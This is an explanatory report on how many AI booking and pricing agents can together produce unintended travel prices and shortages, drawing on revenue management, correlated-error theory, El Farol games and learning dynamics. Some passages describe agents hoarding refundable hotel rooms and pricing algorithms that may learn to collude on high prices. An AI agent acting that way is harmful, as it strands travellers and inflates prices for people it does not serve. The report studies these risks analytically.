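# Unplanned market outcomes when many AI agents set and seek prices, with travel as the main example

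## How travel prices are set and what AI agents do in that market

Airlines and hotels set most of their prices with software, and travellers have begun to use AI agents for some of their searching and booking. An AI agent is software that uses a machine-learning model to take actions, such as booking or repricing, for a person or a firm. When many of these programs work in the same market, their separate actions can together produce prices and shortages that no company or traveller intended.

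Suppose fog closes a large airport on a Friday afternoon and the airlines cancel forty flights. Within a couple of minutes, several thousand agents, each working for one passenger, are searching for the same few hundred seats from a nearby airport and the same hotel rooms near the terminal. The sellers' software detects the surge in demand and withdraws the cheap fares and room rates. Some agents buy at the new price. Others hold two or three refundable rooms while they wait for a seat. By early evening the area's hotels look full, although many of the held rooms will be empty that night. Nobody has observed this sequence, and it could fail at several steps. But some parts of it already exist, and the oldest is the pricing software.

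### How a seat or a room gets its price

An airline cannot sell a seat after the flight leaves, and it cannot add seats if demand turns out to be high. Hotels face the same two limits with rooms on a given night. Airlines and hotels therefore use revenue management, which means forecasting demand and deciding how many seats or rooms to sell at each price.

An airline typically sells one cabin at several fares, each in its own fare class and often with different conditions on refunds, changes or bags. *Nocella Testimony*, given to a US Senate committee, describes one such fare, United's Basic Economy, as the choice for a student whose belongings fit in a backpack and who would rather not pay for services she does not want. The airline then opens and closes classes. Holidaymakers tend to book early and care about price, while business travellers book late and pay more, so the airline holds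 some seats back. If it sold every seat cheaply in March, it would have none left for someone who must fly in June.

In 1972, Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC gave the basic rule for how many seats to hold back for late buyers, who pay a higher fare. Let L be the low fare, H the high fare, and P(y) the forecast probability that at least y late buyers turn up. The airline should hold back the y-th seat as long as H × P(y) is greater than L, because the expected revenue from holding it is then higher than the certain revenue from selling it at the low fare.

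Suppose a plane has 100 seats, with a low fare of $205 and a high fare of $600, and the airline forecasts that the number of late buyers paying the high fare is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30. The chance of at least 20 late buyers is 11 in 30, so the twentieth seat held back for them is worth $220 on average, more than the low fare. The twenty-first is worth only $200, so the airline holds back 20 seats and offers the other 80 at $205.

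Now suppose the airline has sold 65 of those 80 seats when a nearby airport closes, and the forecast of late buyers doubles to anything from 1 to 60. Under the same calculation, the airline now protects 40 seats, which leaves only 60 to sell at the low fare. It has already sold 65, so the program closes the low class at once, as it was designed to. The next person to search sees $600 where the last one saw $205, although nobody at the airline has changed a fare.

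Revenue management systems also update the forecast routinely by comparing bookings so far with the usual pace for that flight. When sales run ahead of that pace, the forecast rises and the system closes cheap fare classes, reopening them if sales lag. Hotels do much the same with room rates, often adding a minimum stay on busy nights. Real systems handle many more than two classes and also account for connecting passengers, cancellations and rivals' fares. Staff can override them, for instance to cap fares in an emergency. Some airlines are also adding machine-learned prices. All of these systems count as pricing algorithms, a term that covers any program that sets or recommends prices, from a fixed rule like Littlewood's to a system that learns.

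### From the seller's system to the traveller's agent

Several layers sit between an airline's reservation system and the traveller. Airlines send fares to travel agents through global distribution systems, the old shared networks for fares and availability, or through a newer standard called New Distribution Capability (NDC). Both require approvals and commercial relationships, as The Business Times' *Last to board* explains, and hotel supply is even more fragmented, so newcomers often depend on aggregators. The next layer is the online travel agency, such as Expedia or Booking.com, and the last is the traveller's own AI agent, if there is one.

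An agent can join this chain by using the airline's website in a browser, as a person would, or by connecting to a data feed further up. Meta's personal agent, Muse, does both for flights. According to Libertatea's *Meta lansează Muse, agentul AI care rezervă biletele de avion*, it can book through Duffel, a British company with real-time connections to airline systems, or it can use the airline's own site and ask the user to log in or approve payment. With the hotel booking that Google began adding to its AI search mode in August 2026, the traveller picks the hotel in Google and a partner such as Booking.com or Expedia takes the payment, according to Observer's *A.I. Is Rewriting Travel Discovery. Can Booking Platforms Keep Up?* (2026).

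Where agents look for flights affects how similar their information is. The consultancy Bain gave three large language models 60 requests to book flights on the main markets of three European airlines, and the models went directly to airline websites only about 5% of the time. They often sent the user to an online agency even when one of those airlines was the first choice. If that pattern holds more widely, many agents will get prices and availability from a few intermediaries.

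### Three kinds of market

In the most established case, sellers use software to set prices in competition with one another, while the buyers may all be human. Each seller's algorithm responds to rivals' prices, either by tracking them directly or by reacting when its own sales slow. Travel has worked roughly like this for decades, and the main concern is where prices settle.

Buyers' agents can also face posted prices, where the seller displays a price and the agent takes it or keeps looking. The agents never exchange messages, but they compete for the same stock, and their combined purchases change the next price each of them sees. Muse booking a flight is an example, as is nearly everything in the airport scenario.

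The third possibility is that agents bargain with each other, which in travel is still mostly hypothetical. Hindustan Times' *‘Works 24/7 to get things done’* reported that Muse can negotiate for its user, but Meta's examples were selling a car for more and lowering a bill, not booking travel. The travel technology company Amadeus has drawn up four scenarios for the years to 2032. In one, AI agents deal directly with the airlines' and hotels' own systems. In another, the agents make good suggestions but fail to handle disruptions and payments. Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg*, which covered the scenarios, adds that they are not forecasts.

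Evidence from one of these markets applies poorly to the others. A laboratory experiment in which two pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high is weak evidence about what happens when ten thousand buyers' agents compete for forty rooms. Similarly, a simulated market of haggling agents is a poor model of a website with a fixed price.

Two more terms apply to all three. An emergent outcome is a pattern in the whole market that no participant intended and that cannot be detected by examining any one participant. The half-empty hotels in the scenario are an example, because an audit of any single agent would show it sensibly holding a room for a stranded client. Emergent outcomes are not necessarily harmful. On a night when rooms are truly scarce, an unplanned rise in rates may direct them to the people who need them most, or at least to those who will pay most.

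A shared shock is one event, such as an airport closure, that reaches many agents at about the same time. Such shocks already affect the AI systems that travel companies use for customer service. When the Indian airline IndiGo suffered mass cancellations in late 2025, the voice bot of the online agency Ixigo resolved more than 150,000 calls from start to finish, according to the company's annual report, as cited by The Business Times. In Semafor's *AI agents will make travel more human, CEOs predict* (2026), Expedia's chief executive described a similar surge after war broke out in the Middle East, and said her staff and software handled each call 9% faster than a year earlier. Neither company described AI agents competing for the remaining seats.

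It is not always clear what counts as an agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from OpenAI, reserves the word "agentic" for systems that pursue complex goals adaptably with limited direct supervision. Littlewood's rule clearly doesn't meet that definition, but Muse probably does. Muse is a language-model agent because its decisions come from a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT.

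### Adoption in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026) listed booking travel among the things it does autonomously, but Muse asks for approval before it completes a purchase, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. It also keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes (Shivam, *Meta's Muse AI agent can book, buy, and browse for you*). For flights, Libertatea reports that Duffel watches for cancellations and offers rebooking options inside Muse. This matters for shared shocks because, if an airport closes, every affected Muse user who booked that way could get the news and a list of alternatives through Duffel's connection at nearly the same moment. Travel Noire's *Meta's 'Muse' Is Partnering With Expedia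 To Bring Hotel Booking To Travelers* described hotel booking through Expedia as coming soon.

On 11 November, two months after the launch, United Airlines took the opposite approach and barred outside AI agents from booking its flights, both on its own website and app and through travel agencies and aggregators. United cited exposed account credentials, unintended purchases and federal rules, such as the requirement that passengers personally confirm that a bag holds nothing prohibited, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The ban covers even assistants that work under the traveller's supervision, and United says it will cancel prohibited bookings without notice, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. Travellers may still use AI to research a trip, as long as the tool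 doesn't access United's site.

United also had a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "another middleman". The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United surely wanted to avoid paying for a surge of them. Southwest, by contrast, released a ChatGPT plugin in October that lets people search and compare before they pay on Southwest's own site. Delta and American have made some allowance for AI-assisted purchases.

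In the same week, four companies showed how an authorized agent purchase could work. PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* (2026) dates its report to 12 November, the day after United's block. An agent from the start-up Booked AI found a live fare through Travelport, a distribution company, paid through Mastercard and got the ticket, all without seeing the card number. According to The Paypers, the customer first approved the specific flight and amount, and the payment system then checked the charge against that approval. A mismatch would have stopped the payment, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval.

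In the airport scenario, that check would halt the purchase if the fare jumped from $205 to $600 between approval and payment, and return the decision to the traveller. Thousands of agents could still search within seconds, but they would buy only as fast as travellers could approve each purchase. The safeguard would weaken if travellers began to approve purchases in advance, with an instruction such as "anything under $700".

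AI agents still complete few bookings. On Booking Holdings' third-quarter call, its finance chief said that traffic from large language models had picked up in recent weeks but still made up well under 1% of room nights on Booking.com, as Boursorama's *Booking s'envole à Wall Street, l'IA séduit les analystes* reported. PYMNTS gives the below-1% figure for the whole group, which sold 345 million room nights that quarter, so the ceiling is roughly 3.5 million room nights. Even that overstates the role of agents, because it would include people who asked a chatbot for ideas, clicked a link and booked for themselves. The count might miss agents that browse like ordinary visitors, but that probably changes it little. United has detected relatively few agent reservations. Uber, which is busier than any airline, handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and AI agents made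 only 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

Part of the explanation is that the tools have been bad at booking. Bain also tried to book with several airlines and two online agencies, using browser agents, plug-ins and generated links. It counted an attempt as a success if it reached the payment page, but no tool managed that reliably. Browser agents got stuck on date pickers and repeated the same steps for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up. Bain's tests are undated, so newer agents may well do better. The Travelport booking avoided the problem by using a data feed.

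Travellers are also hesitant. Of more than 10,000 people surveyed by the airline trade body IATA, 49% had used AI to plan travel, but only 12% in a larger Booking.com survey were comfortable with AI making decisions alone (both figures from Realtid). Yet the Chinese-founded agency Trip.com says that orders placed with its assistant's help grew by about 400% in a year, and that more than half of those who used its hotel comparison chose the hotel the AI recommended (Whittingham, 2026, *How is AI changing the travel industry in 2026*). These are the company's own figures, and the growth rate means little without the starting level. But the hotel figure suggests that AI can steer many travellers towards the same hotels well before they let it pay for bookings.

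### Who raised the concern about collective outcomes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest statement of the concern. It starts from the premise that developers test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will increasingly interact in use. It sorts the resulting failures into three modes, according to the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

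Miscoordination is failure among agents that share exactly the same goal. In travel, this narrow definition would fit a case such as two agents working for one company that each book a room for the same employee. The paper uses "conflict" for any outcome, among agents whose goals only partly overlap, that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else, even if no agent is hostile. One of its examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The spare hotel rooms in the airport scenario are the same kind of conflict, but the consequences are worse because people end up sleeping in the terminal. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and markets are the standard setting. Sellers' algorithms might learn to keep prices high because it is profitable, even if their developers never intended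 it.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that underlie these modes: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Destabilising dynamics and network effects matter most for travel. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another, as when some agents' purchases raise a price and other agents react to the increase. The network effects they describe include the risk that a small number of underlying models will power many agents, so that one flaw or bias appears in all of those agents at once. This risk does not fit neatly into any of the three modes, because agents can all make the same mistake without sharing a goal or competing.

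The Cooperative AI Foundation says in its summary, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics have not yet emerged.

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay published in late 2025 on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, opens with an openly fictional disaster set in July 2028. A bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents respond by starting up servers at rival cloud firms. The rivals' agents mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock new customers out, and the trouble spreads to power grids and stock markets. The essay contrasts this with a mistake in travel booking. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight will be more careful next time, but in a cascade like this one, among millions of agents that all work as designed, no single user has a fault to notice and correct. The essay does not estimate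 how likely such a cascade would be.

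## Theory: how a shared shock can move many agents together

Every agent that looks for a room after an airport closes makes some error. One overestimates how many rooms are left, and another undervalues a room near the terminal. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel when thousands of agents act at once, and the market behaves almost as if every agent had been right. Agents' behaviour is correlated when they err in the same direction at the same time, and their errors then do not cancel. A short piece of algebra shows that even a little correlation matters.

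### How errors add up

Suppose N agents each act with some error. Each agent's error averages zero over many occasions and has variance s², so s is its typical size. Let r be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Start with the sum of the errors. Its variance is made up of N individual variances of s² each, plus a covariance of r·s² for every ordered pair of different agents, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by N²:

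Variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

Mori and Johnson (2026) derive the equivalent formula for total demand in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the formula for the average in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and call r·s² a floor.

N appears only in (1 − r)s²/N. That term shrinks towards zero as agents join, because each agent's private quirks make up a smaller share of the average. The floor contains no N. It is the part of the error that the agents have in common, and averaging many copies of the same error gives the same error back. With s = 1, the standard deviation of the average is:

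| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.1 between agents' errors is so weak that someone comparing two agents would hardly notice it. One agent's error would account for only 1% of the variation in the other's. Yet at that level, the average estimate of 10,000 agents is no more accurate than that of ten independent ones. Suppose a room is worth $150 tonight and each agent's estimate is typically off by $50. The average estimate of 10,000 independent agents would typically be off by 50 cents. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be off by about $16.

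The formula measures scatter around an average error of zero, so it leaves out any constant mistake, such as every agent overvaluing every room by $20. It also does not give the size of r among travel agents, which has to be measured.

### Where the correlation comes from

Agents can make similar errors because they run on the same model, read the same data or follow the same instructions. Ross and colleagues divide each agent's error into a part common to all agents built on the same family of models, a part from the environment all agents share, and a part specific to that agent.

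Suppose, for illustration, that these make up 6%, 4% and 90% of the variance. If every traveller uses the same model family, r is 0.10. If travellers use a great many unrelated families, r falls only to 0.04, and the average of 10,000 agents still has a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.01 if their errors were independent. Using many suppliers averages out the errors that come from the model, but not those that come from the shared environment. Even the model errors may not average out, because when Ross and colleagues compared seven language models, the correlation rose with general ability and a shared provider made no significant difference.

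Language models also seem to be poor at choosing differently from one another, which stranded travellers need their agents to do when rooms are short. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models' choices with people's in experiments with coordination games. The models' choices were much more alike than people's even when nothing rewarded agreement. The models did far better than people when the aim was to match the others, but far worse when the aim was to choose differently.

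The format of a shared data feed can matter as well as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read where the others were, then moved forward, moved back or stayed put. Every matched population of GPT agents synchronized when the positions were given as numerical summaries, and none did when they were given as histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse in one of the two settings. The experiment did not involve travel, but it suggests that a distributor could change how closely agents' bookings cluster just by reformatting its feed.

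Instructions can also align agents, in a way that a test for correlation would miss. In one of Mori and Johnson's set-ups, three agents separately decided in each round whether to request the only available unit of a resource, and more than one request counted as an overload. If each agent requested at random one time in three, overloads would occur in 25.9% of rounds. Agents told to be cautious caused overloads in 25% of rounds, and agents told to be optimistic in 89%. The optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, but they overloaded the system because each of them requested the unit in nearly every round. The variance formula leaves out this kind of constant shared mistake. The exact rates mean little with so few agents, but a company that gives all its customers' agents the same instructions could produce the same effect on a larger scale.

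Shared rules can also make programs without a language model move together. Ross and colleagues give the example of the 2010 flash crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

### Two rooms for every traveller

In an invented example, bad weather strands 600 travellers in a town with 1,000 hotel rooms, all alike and all refundable until midnight. Each traveller's agent holds two rooms, in case one of the hotels has overbooked or turns out to be too far from the airport. The booking system serves the agents in turn, so the first 500 take all 1,000 rooms. The last 100 travellers cannot get a room, even though 500 of the rooms on hold are spares.

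Suppose the hotels start at $100 and raise the rate by 10% after every 100 rooms sold. If each agent booked one room, the 600th and last room sold would cost about $161, and the rate would then rise to about $177 (100 × 1.1⁶). If each agent tried to book two rooms for the same number of travellers, the last agents to find rooms would pay about $236, and the rate would rise to about $259 after the 1,000th sale (100 × 1.1¹⁰).

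The outcome depends on when the agents cancel. If they all drop their spare rooms at eight o'clock, and the hotels lower the rate in the same steps they used to raise it, the rate falls to $161 with 500 rooms still booked. The 100 travellers without rooms then book, and the rate climbs back to $177, the same rate that single bookings would have produced. But 150 travellers hold rooms that cost $195 or more. If their agents watch for price drops, they may book again at the lower rate before cancelling the old room, which sends the rate up and down once more. If the agents wait until just before midnight to cancel, the other 100 travellers may have given up and settled in the terminal, leaving 500 rooms in the town empty for the night.

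Suppose the only change is that hotels charge $20 to cancel. A spare room is worth having only if the first booking might fail. If the agent puts that chance at 5% and the cost of a night without a bed at $300, the spare is worth $15 to the client. That justifies holding it when cancellation is free, but not when it costs $20. With no spares held, all 600 travellers get a room, the rate stops at $177, and 400 rooms are left over.

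A fee works less smoothly if all the agents use the same estimates. At $14, every agent would hold a spare, and at $16, none would, so a hotel that set its fee slightly too low would get no benefit from it. The fee also penalises travellers who cancel because their plans have changed.

If travellers differ, some agents will hold a spare room and others won't. Suppose 400 of the 600 do. The agents then book exactly 1,000 rooms and nobody goes without, but the rate still reaches $259. Duplicate bookings can therefore raise prices by the full amount without leaving anyone stranded, and a regulator who looked only for travellers without rooms would miss them.

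Hotels have a partial defence because they already sell somewhat more rooms than they have, to allow for ordinary cancellations. This helps if they can predict how many bookings will be cancelled. A hotel that expects to lose one booking in ten will still have many empty rooms on a night when it loses half.

### When everyone uses the same forecast

The agents in the hotel example did not consider what other agents might do. Smarter agents might try to forecast the crowd and avoid it, but that can also fail.

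*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, to illustrate the problem. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot confer, and they know only the attendance in past weeks. If they all forecast that 40 will come, all 100 go, and if they all forecast 80, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong in both cases because everyone acted on it.

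Arthur then simulated people who forecast in different ways. Each was randomly given several simple rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago", and acted on whichever had been the most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its mean converged to 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and about 60% forecast fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. This balance restores itself because if 70% of the rules predicted a crowd for a while, only 30 people would come, and people would switch to rules that forecast about 30. The result depends on the rules being varied enough. Arthur pointed out that if every available rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every time.

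In *Shedding light on El Farol*, a later mathematical treatment, even simple automata settle around the bar's capacity. *El Farol Revisited* (2018) shows that mean attendance converges to the capacity people perceive, which may differ from the real one. In travel, a feed that showed held rooms as occupied would give agents the wrong capacity.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplifies the bar problem into what is now known as the minority game. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the less popular side wins a point. Players know only which side won in the last few rounds. Each player has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible recent history. Like Arthur's bar-goers, players use whichever strategy would have done best so far.

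With 1,001 players, the number choosing side A fluctuated around half. Large swings are wasteful, because more players could have joined the winning side without making it the losing one. Challet and Zhang also repeatedly replaced the worst player with an exact copy of the best. Eventually all the players were clones of one successful player, and the result was "tremendous waste".

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo worked out how the swings depend on the variety of strategies. Each player drew two strategies at random from a common pool. With a large pool, the swings grew with the square root of the number of players, as they would if everyone tossed a coin. The swings were much larger than that when the pool was small, and grew in proportion to the number of players.

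This happens because players crowd onto the option that won the last time the same run of results occurred. Suppose A wins after a certain run. Every strategy that recommended A gains a point, so the next time that run occurs, every player who has such a strategy uses it. Each strategy has an even chance of recommending A after that run, so only a quarter of the players have two strategies that both recommend B. The other three quarters choose A and lose.

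The size of the swings connects the minority game to the variance formula. If swings in the total grow with √N, the average swing per player shrinks as players join, like the term (1 − r)s²/N. If they grow with N, the average swing stays the same size however many players there are, like the floor r·s². Between these cases, the players did better than chance. With 101 players who remembered six rounds, the swings were smaller than coin tosses would give, so the choices were slightly negatively correlated on average, although nobody had arranged it.

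Language-model agents do not reliably find this balance. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose each day between two identical roads. The trip took 60 minutes if they split evenly and close to 100 if nearly all took the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When one added sentence warned that many drivers would see the same message and switch, about 96% of the agents took the same road and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

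Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. Feedback keeps correcting the forecasts in Arthur's model, but it did not do so here. Groups of people who got the same warning stayed near an even split. Claude and Gemini agents also shifted away from the recommended road but did not get stuck on the other one, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

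An experiment with two computer servers is closer to a hotel search, because requests can be rejected. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to submit. The larger server could take six jobs per round and the smaller one could take two. When agents could see the previous round's requests and rejections, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger. This happened in all 12 groups. When agents could not see the counts, those rejected mostly tried the same server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

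Whether agents should see less about one another depends on what they are trying to do. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran ten copies of a small language model through six games. More information about the others' past choices tended to help, or do no harm, when the group gained from agreeing. It tended to hurt when the group suffered from crowding or free-riding, as it did in El Farol. They tested only one model. There may also be gentler remedies than hiding information. In another part of the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number without saying what it was for, and agents running on two of the models spread their requests more evenly.

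### Scarcity or amplification

The bar in the El Farol model is quite like a hotel market, except that customers face no price at the door. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, a physics treatment of such models, describes it as an embryonic market with a fixed number of units to allocate each day. In a real market, a price that rises with demand can break up a crowd. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), prices and capacity respond to the agents. The agents made extremely similar choices on the first day, but whether their choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions.

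A price rise after a shock can therefore mean the market is working, because a higher price rations the rooms available and can draw in more. Suppose 1,400 travellers are stranded and the town still has only 1,000 rooms. Some will go without a room no matter what the hotels charge. If the rate stays at $100, the rooms go to the travellers with the fastest agents. If it rises to $220, some travellers take a late bus home and some colleagues share a room. A hotelier may also find it worth calling in staff to open a closed floor.

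This defence has weak points. Willingness to pay is a poor measure of need when a family on a tight budget competes with a business traveller whose employer pays. Hotels can also add few rooms in one night, and much of the price increase may therefore go to the owners of existing rooms. But these objections apply to scarcity pricing in general, whether or not AI agents do the booking.

Similar agents do not always cause problems. In Ross and colleagues' simulated stock market, prices tracked the true value more closely as agents with accurate information did a larger share of the trading. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to using a single algorithm across a domain either fail or are not decisive. But they focus on decisions such as hiring and lending, and their argument applies poorly to agents whose choices directly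 crowd one another out.

Amplification is the part of a price rise caused by duplicated or mistaken demand rather than scarcity. It is the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been if each traveller had been counted once and every agent had had correct information. In the two-room example, the price without amplification is $177. The first $77 of the increase reflects real travellers looking for beds, and the other $82 is amplification. Mistaken demand can amplify a price rise even without duplicates. If agents treat a rising rate as proof that rooms are running out, they will book sooner than they need to, which raises the rate again.

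An amplified price also leads people to make the wrong decisions. A traveller who can afford $200 gives up, even though the town has a room for her. The hotelier opens the closed floor and pays staff to serve guests who won't come.

Scarcity and amplification look much the same on the night itself, with hotels fully booked and rates high. Afterwards, real scarcity leaves the rooms occupied, while duplicate booking leaves a burst of cancellations and no-shows. Cancellations are imperfect evidence, because travellers also cancel when an airport reopens early. A booking platform could spot duplicates sooner by matching its reservations to named travellers, but an agent seeking a reliable backup would place its two bookings on different platforms.

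## Theory: why the market outcome is hard to predict from the agents

Agents can also produce a bad result without sharing a mistake. Even with correct information and a sensible rule, they may never reach the outcome that would suit them best, because each adjusts to a market that the others are changing at the same time. Someone who knew every agent's rule could still misjudge how the market would turn out.

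### Two flights and one rule

Suppose two flights leave for the same city. Flight A uses a larger plane, so its fare rises more slowly as people book. The two fares are equal when 70% of travellers choose A. At that point nobody gains by switching, so 70% is the equilibrium share.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed a crowd facing this kind of choice between two roads. Each traveller has a probability of choosing each option. After every round, the traveller multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller the more the option has just cost, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This rule, multiplicative weights update, is common in machine learning. In a large crowd, the probability of choosing A is also the share of travellers who choose it. If x is that share and b is the equilibrium share, the next share is:

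next x = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

When x is above b, flight A costs more than flight B, the exponential is greater than 1, and A's share falls. The number a, which determines how far it falls, equals N·ln(1/(1 − ε)), where N is the number of travellers and ε is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how sharply each traveller reacts to cost. Costs are scaled so that one extra traveller on each flight adds 1 to the two fares combined. Having more travellers raises a because the same percentage imbalance puts more people on the overfull flight, which widens the gap between the fares.

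With b = 0.7 and 20% of travellers starting on flight A, the shares are:

| Round | a = 5 | a = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 75.3% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 52.1% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 90.3% |
| 7 | 70.0% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 70.0% | 94.3% |

At a = 5 the crowd reaches the equilibrium in two rounds. At a = 12 it comes fairly close to it in round 2, then swings further and further away, and ends up alternating between about 46% and 94%.

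A short calculation explains the difference. The odds of choosing A are x/(1 − x), and the formula multiplies them by exp(−a(x − b)), so the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b) in each round. Let d be a small gap between x and b. The derivative of ln(x/(1 − x)) is 1/(x(1 − x)), so a gap of d in the share is a gap of d/(b(1 − b)) in the log odds. One round later the log-odds gap is d/(b(1 − b)) − a·d. Multiplying by b(1 − b) turns it back into a gap in the share:

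next gap = d × (1 − a·b(1 − b))

The factor in brackets is the slope of the formula at equilibrium. At a = 5 it is −0.05, so a gap of one percentage point shrinks to 0.05 points on the other side of equilibrium. At a = 12 it is −1.52, so the same gap grows to about 1.5 points on the other side, then to about 2.3 points back on the first side. Small gaps shrink to nothing only if a·b(1 − b) is less than 2, so for b = 0.7, a must be below about 9.5.

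With a learning rate of 1%, *a* reaches that limit at about 950 travellers, so a crowd of 900 would settle but a crowd of 1,000 would not. Every traveller follows the same rule in both crowds, so testing one traveller's agent would not reveal the difference.

### Cycles, chaos and reassuring averages

Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average of x is exactly b for any value of a and any starting share between 0 and 1. At a = 12, for example, 46% and 94% average to 70%. An airline that looked only at monthly averages would conclude that the market was in equilibrium.

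The swings would still raise the travellers' average cost. In this model the equilibrium split also has the lowest total cost, and the average cost exceeds that minimum by a fraction equal to the variance of x divided by b(1 − b). For the cycle at a = 12, the excess is about 27%.

If the two flights are identical (b = 0.5), the share settles whenever a is 8 or less. Above 8, almost every starting share leads to a cycle in which the crowd alternates between two shares. As a grows, nearly everyone switches back and forth between the two flights together, and the average cost approaches twice the minimum.

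If the flights differ at all, a large enough value of a produces cycles of every length, together with Li–Yorke chaos. This means there is an infinite set of starting shares in which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. The proof does not show that such starts are typical, and for some values of a the share falls into a regular cycle instead. The results extend to more than two routes, to other cost curves and to travellers who are not all alike.

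Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, had already found cycles and chaos with only two agents. When both agents start with the same probabilities, one of the paper's examples reduces to the formula above with b = 0.75 and a = 24. If x starts at 40%, it is 15% in round nine, but starting at 41% makes it 64%. A forecaster who knew the exact rule but measured the starting share one point too low would be wrong about which flight gets the majority.

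Whether agents cycle or converge also depends on the exact form of the rule. In the version that cycles, an agent multiplies the probability of an option by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost. In another version, the factor is 1 minus ε times the cost. The two are almost the same for small learning rates, but Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the second converges in every congestion game, with any number of agents, as long as the factor stays positive. In their two-agent example, ε is very close to 1, and a cost of one half cuts an option's weight to 0.7% of its previous value under the first version and to 50% under the second. Textbooks often treat the two as interchangeable, so even if a developer accurately describes an agent as using "multiplicative weights", we would not know whether to expect cycles or convergence.

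### How far the model applies to travel

Travellers in the model choose again in every round, but a real passenger who has bought a ticket usually keeps it. The model fits better where agents hold refundable bookings and keep looking for something cheaper, or where the same people make the same trip every week.

The value of a grows with the crowd only if capacity stays fixed. If airlines added seats in proportion to demand, the fare gap would depend on the percentages alone, and a larger market would be no less stable than a small one. That may be roughly true over several years, but not on the evening an airport closes, when demand jumps and the number of seats stays the same. A shared shock could therefore push a stable market over the limit even if the agents do not change.

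One remedy is for agents to react less as they gain experience. This works eventually, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that the wait can be impractically long. The standard guarantee limits an agent's average regret, which is how much worse it has done per round than it would have by always choosing the best single option. The limit is proportional to the largest possible cost divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If a crowd ten times as large makes the largest cost ten times as high, reaching the same limit takes a hundred times as many rounds. The paper also cites simulations in which rules of this family failed to settle when just 20 mobile devices were choosing among three wireless networks.

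Unstable behaviour does not necessarily leave agents worse off. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that in some zero-sum games, players whose strategies never settle still get their best achievable result on average. Congestion is different because all the agents would gain from spreading out, and the swings in their behaviour keep them from doing so.

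### More players

An agent choosing between two flights has very few options. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied how learning behaves in a typical complicated game, where every player has many possible actions. They drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed while the players learned.

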